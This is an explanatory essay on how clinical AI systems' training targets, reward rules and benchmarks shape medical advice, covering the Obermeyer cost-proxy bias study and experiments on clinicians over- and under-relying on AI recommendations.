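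Families, doctors and insurers can disagree in the same way. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) describes a boy of 14 who is shorter than about 90% of boys his age, with no known medical cause. His doctor may think two years of daily growth hormone injections are too much for little or no extra height. The boy may think even a possible two centimetres is worth the injections, and the insurer may disagree with both of them. Better evidence about the hormone would settle only part of this dispute, because the three also differ about how much the extra height is worth.

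A short calculation makes this precise for a preventive drug like Helen's. Let *r* be the patient's ten-year risk of a cardiovascular event without the drug. The relative risk reduction, *RRR*, is the fraction of that risk that the drug removes. *V* is how bad an event would be for the patient, and *b* is the burden of ten years of treatment, including side effects, cost and inconvenience. The patient measures *b* and *V* on the same scale.

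Without the drug, her expected harm is her risk multiplied by the harm of an event:

*r* × *V*

With the drug, her risk is lower but she bears the burden of treatment:

*r* × (1 − *RRR*) × *V* + *b*

The drug is worth taking if the second amount is smaller than the first, which happens when *r* × *RRR* × *V* is greater than *b*. Dividing both sides by *RRR* × *V* gives the action threshold, *r*\*:

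***r*\* = *b* / (*RRR* × *V*)**

Suppose two women, Maria and Joan, each have a 12% risk, and the drug lowers it by a quarter, to 9%. Both rate the harm of an event as 1. Maria doesn't mind taking pills, but Joan hates them and feels tired on this one.

| | Maria | Joan |
|---|---|---|
| Burden of treatment (*b*) | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Action threshold (*r*\*) | 8% | 16% |
| Expected benefit of the drug | 0.03 | 0.03 |
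| Benefit minus burden | +0.01 | −0.01 |

Maria should take the drug and Joan should not, although a risk calculator gives them the same result. The drug would lower each woman's risk by three percentage points. Maria would want a reduction of at least two points to take it, and Joan would want at least four. Vickers and colleagues show how a doctor can learn how much a treatment would burden a patient, by asking for the smallest reduction in risk that would make it worthwhile. A patient who would be undecided at a reduction of five points regards the event the treatment is meant to prevent as about 20 times as bad as the treatment.

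Other researchers have published the same idea in slightly different forms. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) multiplies the harm of treatment by how much the patient minds it compared with the disease. Sinclair, Cook and colleagues (2001) start from the number of people a doctor would be willing to treat to prevent one event. That number is 50 for Maria and 25 for Joan, which gives the same thresholds of 8% and 16%.

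The formula also shows which patients a given threshold suits. If a drug removes a quarter of the risk, a threshold of 7.5%, like the one in the American blood pressure guideline, suits a patient who thinks an event is about 53 times as bad as ten years of treatment. The committee may never have reasoned this way, but anyone who sets a single threshold for everybody assumes a ratio like this.

Vickers and colleagues distinguish between fitting the expected benefit to the patient and fitting the treatment threshold to the patient. A risk score fits only the expected benefit. The software compares Helen's own risk, 8.7%, with a 7.5% threshold that is the same for everyone in her group. The drug would lower her risk by about 2.2 percentage points, but nobody has asked her whether that is enough for her to want to take it.

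**Scoring the decision.** Suppose a clinic has 100 patients at 12% risk, of whom 60 feel as Maria does and 40 as Joan does. The guideline recommends the drug to all of them. If they all take it, guideline concordance is 100% and the drug prevents three events. If each patient chooses what suits her, only the 60 who feel as Maria does take it, so concordance falls to 60% and the drug prevents 1.8 events. The patients benefit more when they choose, even though both measures are lower. After subtracting the burden of treatment, their total gain is equivalent to preventing 0.6 of an event, compared with 0.2 when everyone takes the drug. A system scored on guideline concordance would count Joan's choice as an error, though it is right for her, and a trial that counted only strokes and heart attacks would not show that treating everyone leaves the patients worse off overall.

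Doctors can learn what patients want through shared decision making, in which doctor and patient discuss the options before choosing. According to *Shared Decision-Making Strategies for Best Care*, published by the US National Academy of Medicine, the term seems to come from a 1982 report by a presidential commission of scholars in law, medicine and bioethics. Research has linked shared decision making to how patients think and feel about their care, but good evidence that it improves their health is lacking. This may be partly because a good decision can leave a patient at higher risk. Joan accepts a higher risk of an event by declining the drug, so her decision would count against shared decision making in a study of health outcomes.

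The size of the problem depends on how much patients differ and how close their risk is to the threshold. For bacterial meningitis, antibiotics are so effective and the disease so deadly that the threshold is close to zero for everyone, and asking patients to weigh the burden of treatment would only waste time. Preferences matter most where the benefit is modest and the treatment lasts for years, as with many preventive drugs.

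One weakness of the formula is that it assumes the drug removes the same fraction of risk from everyone. Djulbegovic and colleagues accept this because nobody can know a drug's effect on one patient in advance, so individual care still depends on averages from trials. Preferences are also hard to measure. Yu and colleagues note that people's answers change with how a question is asked, and that asking each patient takes time. Joan's preferences might also change if, after a month, the pills bother her less than she expected.

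More individualized predictions do not help every patient. Vickers and colleagues tested prediction models on data that included trials of chemotherapy for colorectal cancer. Patients who required a moderate benefit before accepting chemotherapy did better on average if they used the model's estimate of their own benefit. Those who would accept chemotherapy for a tiny benefit did worse. They would nearly always choose treatment, so the model could change their decision only by predicting almost no benefit. When that prediction was wrong, they missed a treatment they would have wanted. Patients who required a very large benefit also did worse with the model.

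### When judgement is only habit

Defenders of consistent advice reply that doctors can describe almost any habit as individual judgement. The Vermont doctors who removed so many children's tonsils presumably believed each child needed the operation. When critics said that everyone already practised evidence-based medicine, Sackett and colleagues, who shared this concern, pointed to striking variations in how often doctors gave particular treatments and in how far doctors considered patients' values.

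Defaults can strongly influence doctors' treatment decisions. RheumNow's *Can EMR Treatment Suggestions Improve Decision Making* describes a trial with 402 American primary care doctors that varied how many suitable alternatives to the current treatment appeared in the electronic record. When doctors saw one alternative, 44% chose to change the treatment, and when they saw two or more, 62% did. A longer list is more likely to include something that suits the patient, which may explain part of the difference, but the screen's layout probably influenced some decisions too.

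Bias is a more serious worry than habit. A doctor may assume that an old man would not want surgery, or that a poor woman would not keep taking her pills, without asking either. She may believe she is fitting care to the patient. If she assumes such things more often about some groups than others, those groups will get less treatment, and she will record only clinical judgement as the reason. A doctor following a fixed rule would at least have offered the treatment to everyone who qualified.

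Clinicians also have a professional interest in keeping the final say. In *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, Abu Assab, Al Bahar and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 doctors, nurses, pharmacists and other professionals. They supported AI as an aid to their judgement but not as a substitute for it. Their view may well be right, but it is not evidence that patients do better when clinicians have the final say.

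The best answer to these objections is that fitting care to a patient requires finding something out about the patient. An interaction between two drugs, a flight of stairs and Joan's wish for at least a four-point reduction are facts that a doctor can write down and a colleague can check. A doctor who departs from the guideline should be able to say what differs from the panel's assumptions, whether it is the patient's risk, the drug's likely effect, the burden of treatment or the harm of an event. A doctor who only feels that someone "isn't the type" for a treatment hasn't identified any such difference. The facts won't always be as clear as Meehl's broken leg, but asking about them gives a doctor a better reason for an exception than guessing does.

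Variation in treatment is good when it comes from patients giving different answers, because it is a sign that doctors listened. But if the same patient would get a different plan from another doctor, the likely cause is habit or bias, and more consistent advice would help.

Weiner and colleagues showed that researchers can assess this kind of judgement without measuring whether care followed guidelines. Two coders worked independently on each recording. For each warning sign, they wrote down a question that a careful doctor would ask, then listened for a similar question and for a plan that dealt with the patient's answer. The method takes far more work than counting prescriptions in a database, which may be why hospitals rarely measure care this way.

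Time is a harder problem for those who favour individual care. Boyd and colleagues doubted that a doctor could easily cover the whole plan for their invented patient in a 15-minute visit, and the doctors in the 2010 study missed about half of the hints about patients' circumstances. In a short appointment, a patient who doesn't get the guideline's treatment may get whatever her doctor usually prescribes.

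## The case that the training target decides whose needs count

Defenders of consistent advice and defenders of individual care mostly argue about what a doctor should do once the software has given its advice. Other critics focus on an earlier decision, the developers' choice of training target. They argue that this choice determines much of what the software can recommend and for whom, and that even a careful doctor can't easily undo its effects.

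The argument applies even when developers are careful and well-meaning. To find the patients with the greatest need, they have to turn "need" into a number that already exists in thousands of records. They could use cost, the number of diagnoses, hospital admissions or survival, and each puts different patients at the top of the list.

### How an objective enters a system

Yu and colleagues show that even a simple equation involves such choices. The equation uses the level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood, because measuring filtration directly is laborious. Its developers' target was an estimate close to the measured value. Most of the people in the original data were Black or white, so nobody knew how well the equation worked for many other groups. Until 2021, guidelines recommended adjusting the result according to whether the patient was Black.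 The adjustment made the estimates more accurate, but critics worried that it delayed Black patients' eligibility for a transplant. A national task force then recommended a new equation that leaves out race, to balance accuracy against equity.

Developers also need a scoring rule, which sets how much each kind of mistake counts. Suppose a program flags patients for extra care, and its developers treat missing a patient who needs it as *k* times as bad as flagging one who doesn't. For a patient whose probability of needing care is *p*, leaving her out does an average harm of *p* × *k*, and flagging her does an average harm of 1 − *p*. Flagging her is better when:

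***p* > 1 / (1 + *k*)**

If missing a patient who needs care is as bad as flagging one who doesn't, the program should flag patients with more than a 50% chance of needing care. If missing a patient is nine times as bad, it should flag everyone above 10%. A patient with a 30% chance gets help only under the second rule, although the prediction about her is the same under both.

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. In a further stage, they pay people to write good answers and rank the model's own, then adjust the model to produce more of what these people prefer. Yu and colleagues report that OpenAI used only about 40 contractors for this stage of InstructGPT, an early model of this kind. Raters preferred its answers to those of GPT-3, a model more than 100 times its size. A hospital or software company can then change the model's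 behaviour again by adding its own instructions.

### Cost in place of need

The best-documented case concerns software that helps American health systems choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained one widely used program's inputs, scores and target from a large academic hospital. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million Americans a year.

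The hospital automatically identified patients for the extra-care programme if their score was above the 97th percentile. If it was above the 55th, the hospital asked their doctors to consider enrolling them. The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients with how ill they were in the year the score was meant to predict.

The developer had left race out of the inputs and trained the software on insurance claims to predict each patient's total medical costs. The predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues found that among patients in the top 5% of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients, so anyone checking only the cost predictions would have found little wrong.

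Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. They had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and at the 97th percentile they had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

Two patients with the same score can be unequally ill, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a health system spends $5,000 a year on each chronic illness of a white patient and $4,000 on each chronic illness of a Black patient. A white patient with four illnesses and a Black patient with five will both cost $20,000 a year, so software that predicts cost perfectly will give them the same score. Better data or a better formula wouldn't fix this, because the cost prediction is already correct.

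In the real data, care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, although everyone in the study had insurance. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons. Poorer patients may struggle to get time off work, childcare or transport to a clinic. Some Black patients distrust the health system, and some doctors treat them differently. Because less had been spent on Black patients, the software gave them lower priority for help.

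The study's best-known figures come from a simulation. The researchers replaced white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients from below it, until the next two candidates for a swap were equally ill. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, the share of Black patients above it rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This increase measures the size of the disparity. No software had achieved it, and the researchers used information about patients' later illnesses that nobody has when the score is due.

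The researchers also trained new models, which gives a better idea of what a developer could do. One model predicted total cost, another the avoidable costs of emergency visits and hospital stays, and a third the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. All three excluded race. In the highest-risk group, the share of Black patients was 14.1% with the cost model and 26.7% with the chronic-conditions model. The chronic-conditions model was somewhat worse at predicting cost. The 3% of patients with the highest predicted costs accounted for 16.5% of all costs, compared with 12.1% for the 3% with the most predicted illness.

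The number of illnesses is still a proxy for need. A patient who rarely sees a doctor may have unrecorded illnesses, and the Black patients in the study had fewer outpatient visits than the white patients despite being sicker. The number of illnesses also doesn't show who would benefit most from a nurse's help. Health systems assume that the sickest patients benefit most, but some may be too ill for the programme to help, and others may already have good care.

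Doctors had a say in who joined the programme, so they had a chance to correct for the software's target. To see whether they did, the researchers compared the people who enrolled, 1.3% of the sample, with those who would have enrolled if the same places had been filled in other ways.

| How the places are filled | Share of Black patients |
|---|---|
| Actual enrolment, after doctors' decisions | 19.2% |
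| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% |
| The sickest (by prediction) among patients with similar scores | 26.9% |
| Highest predicted cost | 17.2% |
| Most predicted chronic conditions | 29.2% |

The doctors' decisions raised the share of Black patients by about one percentage point over random choice, a difference that could be due to chance. Choosing the sickest patients at each score would have raised it by almost nine points. This is strong evidence for the critics' claim that review by a doctor doesn't make up for a poor training target. However, it comes from one hospital, and administrative rules also affected who could enrol.

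Cost was an understandable target because the programme existed partly to save money, insurers record costs carefully, and non-profit hospitals and government agencies used similar models. But according to Obermeyer and colleagues, the software's stated purpose was to find people with complex health needs. An available alternative target served that purpose better. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reported that Obermeyer's team was working with the developer to address the problem.

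### A guideline as the target

A language model can also be trained to agree with guidelines. In *MedGuideX*, Shen, Cao and colleagues (2026) describe how to do this without asking doctors to grade each answer. They use one language model to extract recommendations from American guidelines, turn each into a decision tree, and convert the tree into a short computer program. The program takes facts about a patient, such as age and kidney function, and returns what the guideline recommends. The researchers then invent patients, run the program on them, and use its output as the correct answer.

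In the first of two training stages, the model learns to imitate worked explanations of the right answers. In the second, it produces its own answers, each of which receives a reward of 1 if the final answer matches the program's output, 0 if it doesn't, and −1 if the format is wrong. The researchers adjust the model to make rewarded answers more likely.

The method raised the model's average accuracy on four tests of medical knowledge and reasoning from 53.3% to 58.8%. Training the same model on the plain text of guidelines lowered its average to 48.5%, so the gain seems to come from practice in applying the rules. Two doctors compared the model's explanations with those of GPT-5 on 30 cases that both models had diagnosed correctly. Excluding ties, they preferred the smaller model's explanations in about 77% of their judgements.

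Some of the training questions teach the model that a change in the patient can change the answer. For these, the researchers alter one fact, such as the severity of a symptom, and keep only the cases where the recommendation changes. Defenders of individual care would welcome this, but the researchers alter only facts that the guideline already mentions. If a guideline has no condition for caring duties, its program returns the same recommendation for Helen whether or not her husband wakes her at night.

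Shen and colleagues also discard recommendations that don't describe a concrete action or can't be written as a condition followed by an action. Advice to weigh a drug's burden against the patient's goals would probably be hard to put in this form. The questions used in the reward stage give the model every fact the program uses, so the model never has to get information from the patient. A model that told Joan she could reasonably decline the drug would get a reward of 0 if the program's output was "start medication".

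In *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026), Lu, Guo and colleagues describe MedDEx, a system that keeps the rules of a clinical guideline outside the language model. The model reads the patient's record and fills in a fixed list of conditions. Ordinary software then applies the guideline's rules to the list and selects the permitted treatments. Finally, the model writes a plan using only those treatments.

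With MedDEx, the same list of conditions always leads to the same recommendation, and a doctor can see which condition led to it. This restores the consistency that made Meehl's formulas useful and that language models can lack. On one test of guideline decisions, MedDEx reached the correct conclusion in 96% of cases, against 84% for the best method that left the decision to the same language model. On another test, its advantage was less than half a percentage point.

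In a test with lung cancer cases, Lu and colleagues gave the rules and the language model identical information about each patient. The rules selected the same treatment scenario as the clinicians' plans in 79.9% of cases, and the best version of the language model did in 59.5%. When the researchers gave the rules a loose written summary and a cancer stage guessed by the model, instead of the structured list and separately worked-out stage, agreement fell from 67.0% to 24.7%. The system therefore depends heavily on how well the language model reads the record. The language models tested identified the exact cancer stage in only 18–32% of cases, depending on the model and the language of the record.

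The list of conditions limits what MedDEx can take into account. The language model receives the whole record again when it writes the plan, so it could mention a patient's fear of surgery or her long journey to the hospital. If the guideline permits several treatments, such facts might affect which one the model recommends, but they can't add a treatment that the rules have excluded. The rules' results also differed from the clinicians' plans in a fifth of the lung cancer cases. Some of those differences may come from misread records and others from clinicians who had good reasons to depart from the guideline, but the score counts them all as errors. Lu and colleagues themselves say that agreement on such tests doesn't establish clinical reliability.

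### Points for a good answer

Scoring answers against criteria written by doctors allows a wider range of targets. The best-known example is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. It contains 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians helped write the criteria for judging a model's next reply. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. Another language model checks which criteria the reply meets, and the score is the reply's total points divided by the maximum possible.

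Suppose someone like Helen asks whether she should start a blood pressure drug, and a doctor writes the criteria for scoring the reply. The doctor gives five points for explaining the guideline's threshold, three for suggesting readings at home, and four for asking about dizziness or falls. A reply that meets only the first two criteria earns 8 of 12 points, or 67%. If the doctor hadn't thought of asking about dizziness or falls, the same reply would earn 8 of 8, or 100%.

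HealthBench gives points for asking about a patient's circumstances only where a physician wrote that into the criteria. Physicians did so for some conversations, and seeking missing context is one of the test's seven themes. This is an advantage over a reward based only on matching a guideline. But the test scores a single reply, so a model can earn points for a question without having to use the answer. It would therefore not detect the failure that Weiner's team saw in doctors who asked the right question and then ignored the answer.

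HealthBench is a test, but developers can turn any such test into a training target by rewarding a model for high scores or by releasing whichever version scores best.

Writing criteria by hand takes many hours of doctors' time. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) use language models for most of this work. The models convert 436 entries from BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for clinicians, into thousands of invented cases with reference answers. After the researchers have checked its grading against physicians' ratings, a language model grades each plan on a four-point scale, from a major deviation to an acceptable plan.

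Nine primary care doctors worked through 200 of these cases. Their plans earned the top grade 50.5% of the time before they saw AI recommendations and 70.0% afterwards, mainly because they left out fewer steps. The cases include other illnesses and reasons to avoid a drug, so the test covers more than the simplest version of each disease. Bergamaschi and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians often have sound reasons to depart from standard care, including patients' preferences. But the grading can account for such a reason only if the reference answer includes it.

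The reference work has American and international editions, which make different recommendations for some patients. The researchers wrote separate criteria for 731 cases where the editions differ. The same plan for the same patient could therefore earn the top grade under one edition and a lower grade under the other.

### Survival as the only reward

A developer could try to avoid guidelines and proxies by rewarding the system according to what happens to the patient. Komorowski and colleagues tried this in 2018 with the AI Clinician, which recommended treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Doctors treat sepsis with fluids and with drugs that raise blood pressure, but often disagree about the doses.

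The researchers used the records of about 17,000 intensive care patients, divided into four-hour periods. For each period, the program could choose one of 25 combinations of fluid and drug doses. It received a large reward if the patient survived and an equal penalty if the patient died, and it worked backwards from these outcomes to estimate which doses made survival more likely. In a second set of records, deaths were least common among patients whose doctors happened to give doses close to the program's choices.

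Critics pointed out that nobody had treated a patient on the program's advice. Doctors give different doses to sicker patients, partly because of things they see at the bedside and never record, so a dose can look harmful because doctors reserve it for people who are already dying. Few patients received treatment that matched the program's choices throughout a long stay, which also makes estimates of the program's benefit unreliable. In 2019, Jeter and colleagues examined its recommendations for individual patients and questioned whether they made clinical sense.

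Survival is closer to what most patients want than cost or guideline concordance. It is also harder for a model to learn from, because it is known only after dozens of decisions and no one can tell from the record which of them mattered. A program can check a recommendation against guidelines immediately, which gives developers a practical reason to train on guideline concordance, even though it is less meaningful.

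Even a perfect estimate would not have distinguished a patient who went home well from one who survived with severe disability, because the reward was the same for both. The reward also counted every death as a failure, including the death of a patient who had asked for comfort care and no further intensive treatment.

### One case, several advisers

Developers' choices don't completely determine a language model's advice, because users can give the model a role. Yu and colleagues gave GPT-4 the case of the short 14-year-old boy and asked it to respond as his doctor, the insurance company and his parents. The medical facts were the same each time, but the model adapted its advice to the party it was representing. Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025) reports that Isaac Kohane, one of Yu's co-authors, presented a case like this at a training programme for healthcare innovators.

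This demonstration shows that one model can serve parties with conflicting interests. It doesn't show how often or how strongly the model's advice changes. Measuring that would take many cases and repeated runs. A doctor might never know which role the model was given, since a hospital or insurer can write the instruction in a part of the software she doesn't see.

Kohane, the legal scholar Susan Wolf and others have proposed a label in the journal NEJM AI to make such leanings visible. *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?*, the University of Minnesota's announcement of their paper, notes that some tools may put saving money first while others favour patients' autonomy or aggressive treatment. *Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels*, an article on the site HealthManagement, says testers would give a system a library of short cases in which reasonable people disagree because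 they value different things. A "Values In the Model" label would then report how the system's choices compare with those of groups such as patients and insurers.

Suppose a system makes the same choice as most insurers in 85 of 100 such cases, but the same choice as most patients in only 60. A hospital that knew this and wanted to put patients' wishes first could pick a different product or warn its doctors. It couldn't learn how often the system's choices match those of patients or insurers from a figure for diagnostic accuracy.

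The label would describe the system only as the testers set it up, so a hospital that later added its own instructions would need to test it again. It would also compare the system's advice only with what most patients prefer. If 60 of 100 patients feel as Maria does and 40 as Joan does, a system that always follows the majority preference would look patient-centred but give patients like Joan the wrong advice.

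### No target is neutral

A sceptic can accept all of this and still argue that the critics have mistaken a feature of every decision about care for a fault in software. Someone has to choose a target, every target favours some patients over others, and nobody can tell from a label which target to choose. Doctors have targets too, such as finishing the clinic on time or meeting an insurer's quality standards, and they rarely write them down.

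Supporters of this view can reply that some targets are worse than others even by the standards of the people who chose them. A health system that wants to find its sickest patients can test whether cost or a count of illnesses identifies them better. Yu and colleagues mention a similar case with knee X-rays. Radiologists' standard severity grades left much of the difference in pain between Black and white patients unexplained. A model trained on the pain that patients reported found features in the knee that the grades had missed and that explained more of the difference. Developers can also correct a target once and change the advice for everyone, which is far easier than changing the habits of thousands of doctors.

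The sceptic's point is stronger when the parties want different things. In the growth hormone case, a developer would still have to side with the boy or the insurer. Yu and colleagues note that methods for combining a group's preferences have inherent limits and may produce a result that doesn't match what any particular member wants. In such cases, someone has to decide who has the authority to choose. A label can at least show a hospital or a patient that the developer has already chosen.

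### When the target is unpublished

Obermeyer and colleagues could trace the disparity to its cause because they knew what the program was trained to predict. They point out that researchers usually lack this access to commercial software and can only guess why it treats groups differently. Their evidence comes from one product at one hospital, with data from 2013 to 2015. They regard the product as typical, and a Society of Actuaries evaluation of the ten most widely used programs judged accuracy by how well the programs predicted cost. Similar disparities are therefore likely wherever a program predicts cost and health systems spend less on one group than on another that is equally ill. Their size in other products, or in newer versions, is unknown.

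Inferring a target from a system's behaviour is even harder. If an insurer's software often recommends ending payment for a nursing home stay earlier than doctors advise, its developer may have trained it to save money. Alternatively, the developer may have trained it to predict the length of an average stay, and the insurer may have used that average as a limit. Patients would lose the same days of care either way, but fixing the first problem would require changing the training target, while fixing the second would require changing how the insurer uses the prediction.

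A language model's advice could favour one party because of the text it was trained on, the preferences of the people who ranked its answers, or an instruction from the company that sells it. A test like the one with the short boy can show that the advice favours one party, but not why. OpenAI has not published the exact training details of GPT-4.

Hospitals can check for the kind of harm Obermeyer and colleagues found without knowing the training target. They can take patients with the same score, divide them by race, income or disability, and compare how ill each group turned out to be. Obermeyer told Scientific American that he hoped developers would run basic audits of this kind before a product reached patients.

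## Do clinicians follow wrong advice and reject right advice?

Hospitals usually have a clinician read a system's advice before anyone acts on it, partly to catch wrong advice. In the extra-care programme that Obermeyer's team studied, doctors' review changed the result very little, but those doctors didn't know where the scores were misleading. Other researchers have tested review more directly by showing clinicians advice that the researchers knew to be right or wrong.

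To count both over-reliance and under-reliance, a study has to record what the doctor would have decided alone, what the system advised, and which answer was right. Most of the experiments lack at least one of these.

### Deliberately wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues that found some of the largest effects. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The drop was smaller among very experienced radiologists, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

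The suggestions did not come from a real product, and radiologists in a hospital might soon stop trusting a system that was wrong in 30% of cases. The study is good evidence that wrong advice can mislead experts, but its evidence on how often this happens is weak.

Training doctors in the weaknesses of AI doesn't remove the problem. In 2025 Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences led a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. It tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o as well as conventional references. Half of the doctors were given the model's original recommendations,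 and the other half were given versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

Graders who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Doctors with error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and doctors with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The flawed advice contained errors in three of the six cases, so if scores on the other three were unaffected, the loss on the flawed cases was about 28 points. Doctors could choose whether to use the advice, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% in each group consulted it.

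Qazi and colleagues' trial had no group without AI, so it showed that doctors do worse with flawed advice than with sound advice, but not how much worse than with no advice. If doctors working alone would have scored 75%, the flawed advice barely hurt them, and most of the gap between the groups came from sound advice helping the other group. If they would have scored 85% alone, the flawed advice accounts for the whole gap.

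Wrong automated advice has also led to unnecessary treatment. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of computer readings of electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) that wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm and blood clotting. They caught most of the errors and so did much better than the radiologists in the mammogram study.

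One trial with real patients found no sign that doctors copied a language model. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, some specialists received a chatbot's assessment of the patient. The researchers then tried to tell from the doctors' notes who had received one, and did little better than chance. The two groups' notes also didn't differ significantly in the diagnoses, tests or treatments they recorded. But these results don't show whether the doctors weighed the assessments carefully or ignored them, and comparing whole groups of notes could miss a few cases in which a doctor adopted a mistake.

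### Both errors in one study

The most complete measurement comes from Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They built CORA, which searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook for passages relevant to a question. If the passages seem insufficient, it searches again with a different query, up to three rounds total. A language model then answers from the passages and cites the ones it used.

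Forty-six physicians working in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. For each question, the physician first chose an answer alone, then saw CORA's answer with its cited passages and judged whether each passage supported that answer. The physician then kept or changed the initial choice. The invitation didn't mention that CORA would sometimes be wrong.

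| | Right after seeing CORA | Wrong after seeing CORA | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right alone | 498 | 23 | 521 |
| Wrong alone | 110 | 105 | 215 |
| Total | 608 | 128 | 736 |

The physicians were right 521 times before seeing CORA's answer and 608 times after, so their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 errors and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved, eight stayed the same and one did worse.

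When CORA was right and the physician had been wrong (171 decisions), physicians changed to the right answer in 110 (64.3%) and rejected it in 61. When the physician had been right and CORA was wrong (48 decisions), physicians kept their own answer in 31 (64.6%) and gave it up in 17 (35.4%). By subtraction, the other six right answers that physicians gave up were on questions where CORA had agreed with them, so following wrong advice can't explain those losses.

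By these counts, CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%, so physicians would have got 36 more answers right if they had copied it every time. They missed 61 right answers by rejecting right advice and 17 by accepting wrong advice, which supports Rajpurkar and Topol's complaint that doctors give AI too little weight. But copying would also have lost all 48 answers that only the physician had right, including the 31 that physicians kept despite CORA's advice.

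Under-reliance is a common explanation for why GPT-4 alone outscored doctors who had access to it in the earlier trial. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a 2026 review, notes that the trial did not identify overconfidence as the cause of the doctors' small gain. CORA is better evidence on this point because every physician saw the system's answer and the researchers knew what each physician had thought before seeing it.

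**The effect of citations.** The physicians' behaviour depended heavily on whether they thought that at least one cited passage supported CORA's answer.

| | A citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong: changed to the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

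Physicians resisted wrong answers 92% of the time when no citation seemed to support them, but only 34.8% of the time when one did. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a cited passage can concern the right disease and drug without containing the fact that would make the answer correct, and that physicians did not reliably notice when that fact was missing. Developers often add citations so that doctors can check an answer, but here the citations may have made checking seem unnecessary.

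The two groups of decisions made after wrong advice contain only 25 and 23 decisions. The 95% confidence intervals are 79.2% to 100% and 17.2% to 52.6%, so the gap is probably real but its size is uncertain. The researchers also didn't control which citations seemed supportive. Physicians who already doubted their own answers may have been more likely both to see support in a passage and to change their minds, so their doubt, rather than the citations, may explain part of the difference.

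The study had no group that reconsidered each question without CORA's advice, so some of the improvement could have come from reconsidering alone. In 44 decisions, neither the physician nor CORA was right at first, and the physician never went on to reach the right answer. If reconsidering alone helped much, we might expect physicians to have corrected a few of these. But these may have been the hardest questions, and CORA's wrong suggestions may have kept physicians from finding the right answer.

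The physicians in the study were probably more careful than they would be at work, because they gave their own answer before seeing CORA's and had to judge every citation before they could continue. But the researchers forbade them to look anything up, so they couldn't check a doubtful passage against another source. The researchers also used only questions for which CORA classified the evidence it found as sufficient, which made up 45.5% of the full set.

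### When following advice lowers accuracy

We can use the two rates from the CORA study to estimate roughly when advice would do more harm than good. Let *S* be the number of cases in which only the system is right, and *C* the number in which only the clinician is right. Let *u* be the share of the first group in which clinicians adopt the system's answer, and *g* the share of the second in which they give up their own.

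The advice adds *u* × *S* right answers and removes *g* × *C*. Accuracy therefore falls when:

***C* / *S* > *u* / *g***

With CORA's figures, *u* / *g* is 0.643 / 0.354, or about 1.8. The average falls only if cases in which the clinician alone is right outnumber those in which the system alone is right by more than about 1.8 to 1. In the study, the clinician alone was right in 48 cases and the system alone in 171, a ratio of 0.28 to 1. A clinician who always copied the system would have *u* and *g* both equal to 1, so her accuracy would fall if *C* exceeded *S*. The physicians' ability to tell good advice from bad raised the ratio *C* / *S* at which accuracy starts to fall from 1 to about 1.8.

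The limit is approximate, ranging from about 1.2 to 3.3 between the least and most favourable ends of both confidence intervals. It was lower when a citation seemed to support the advice, which left less room for the system to be wrong. In those cases, physicians took up 76.9% of the system's right answers and gave up 65.2% of their own right answers, so the limit was about 1.2, compared with about 4.3 when no citation seemed to support the advice.

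If losing a right answer does three times as much harm as gaining one does good, the limit drops from 1.8 to 0.6, which is still about twice the ratio in the study.

### Patients whose decisive facts are missing from the record

The doctor and the system work from the same facts in a written test, but in a clinic the software has only Helen's record, while her doctor may also know about her nights and her dizziness. If those facts change the right plan, the software will be wrong and a doctor who has asked about them may be right. Such patients would add to *C* and hardly at all to *S*. The CORA study didn't test this, so it remains an inference from how the systems work.

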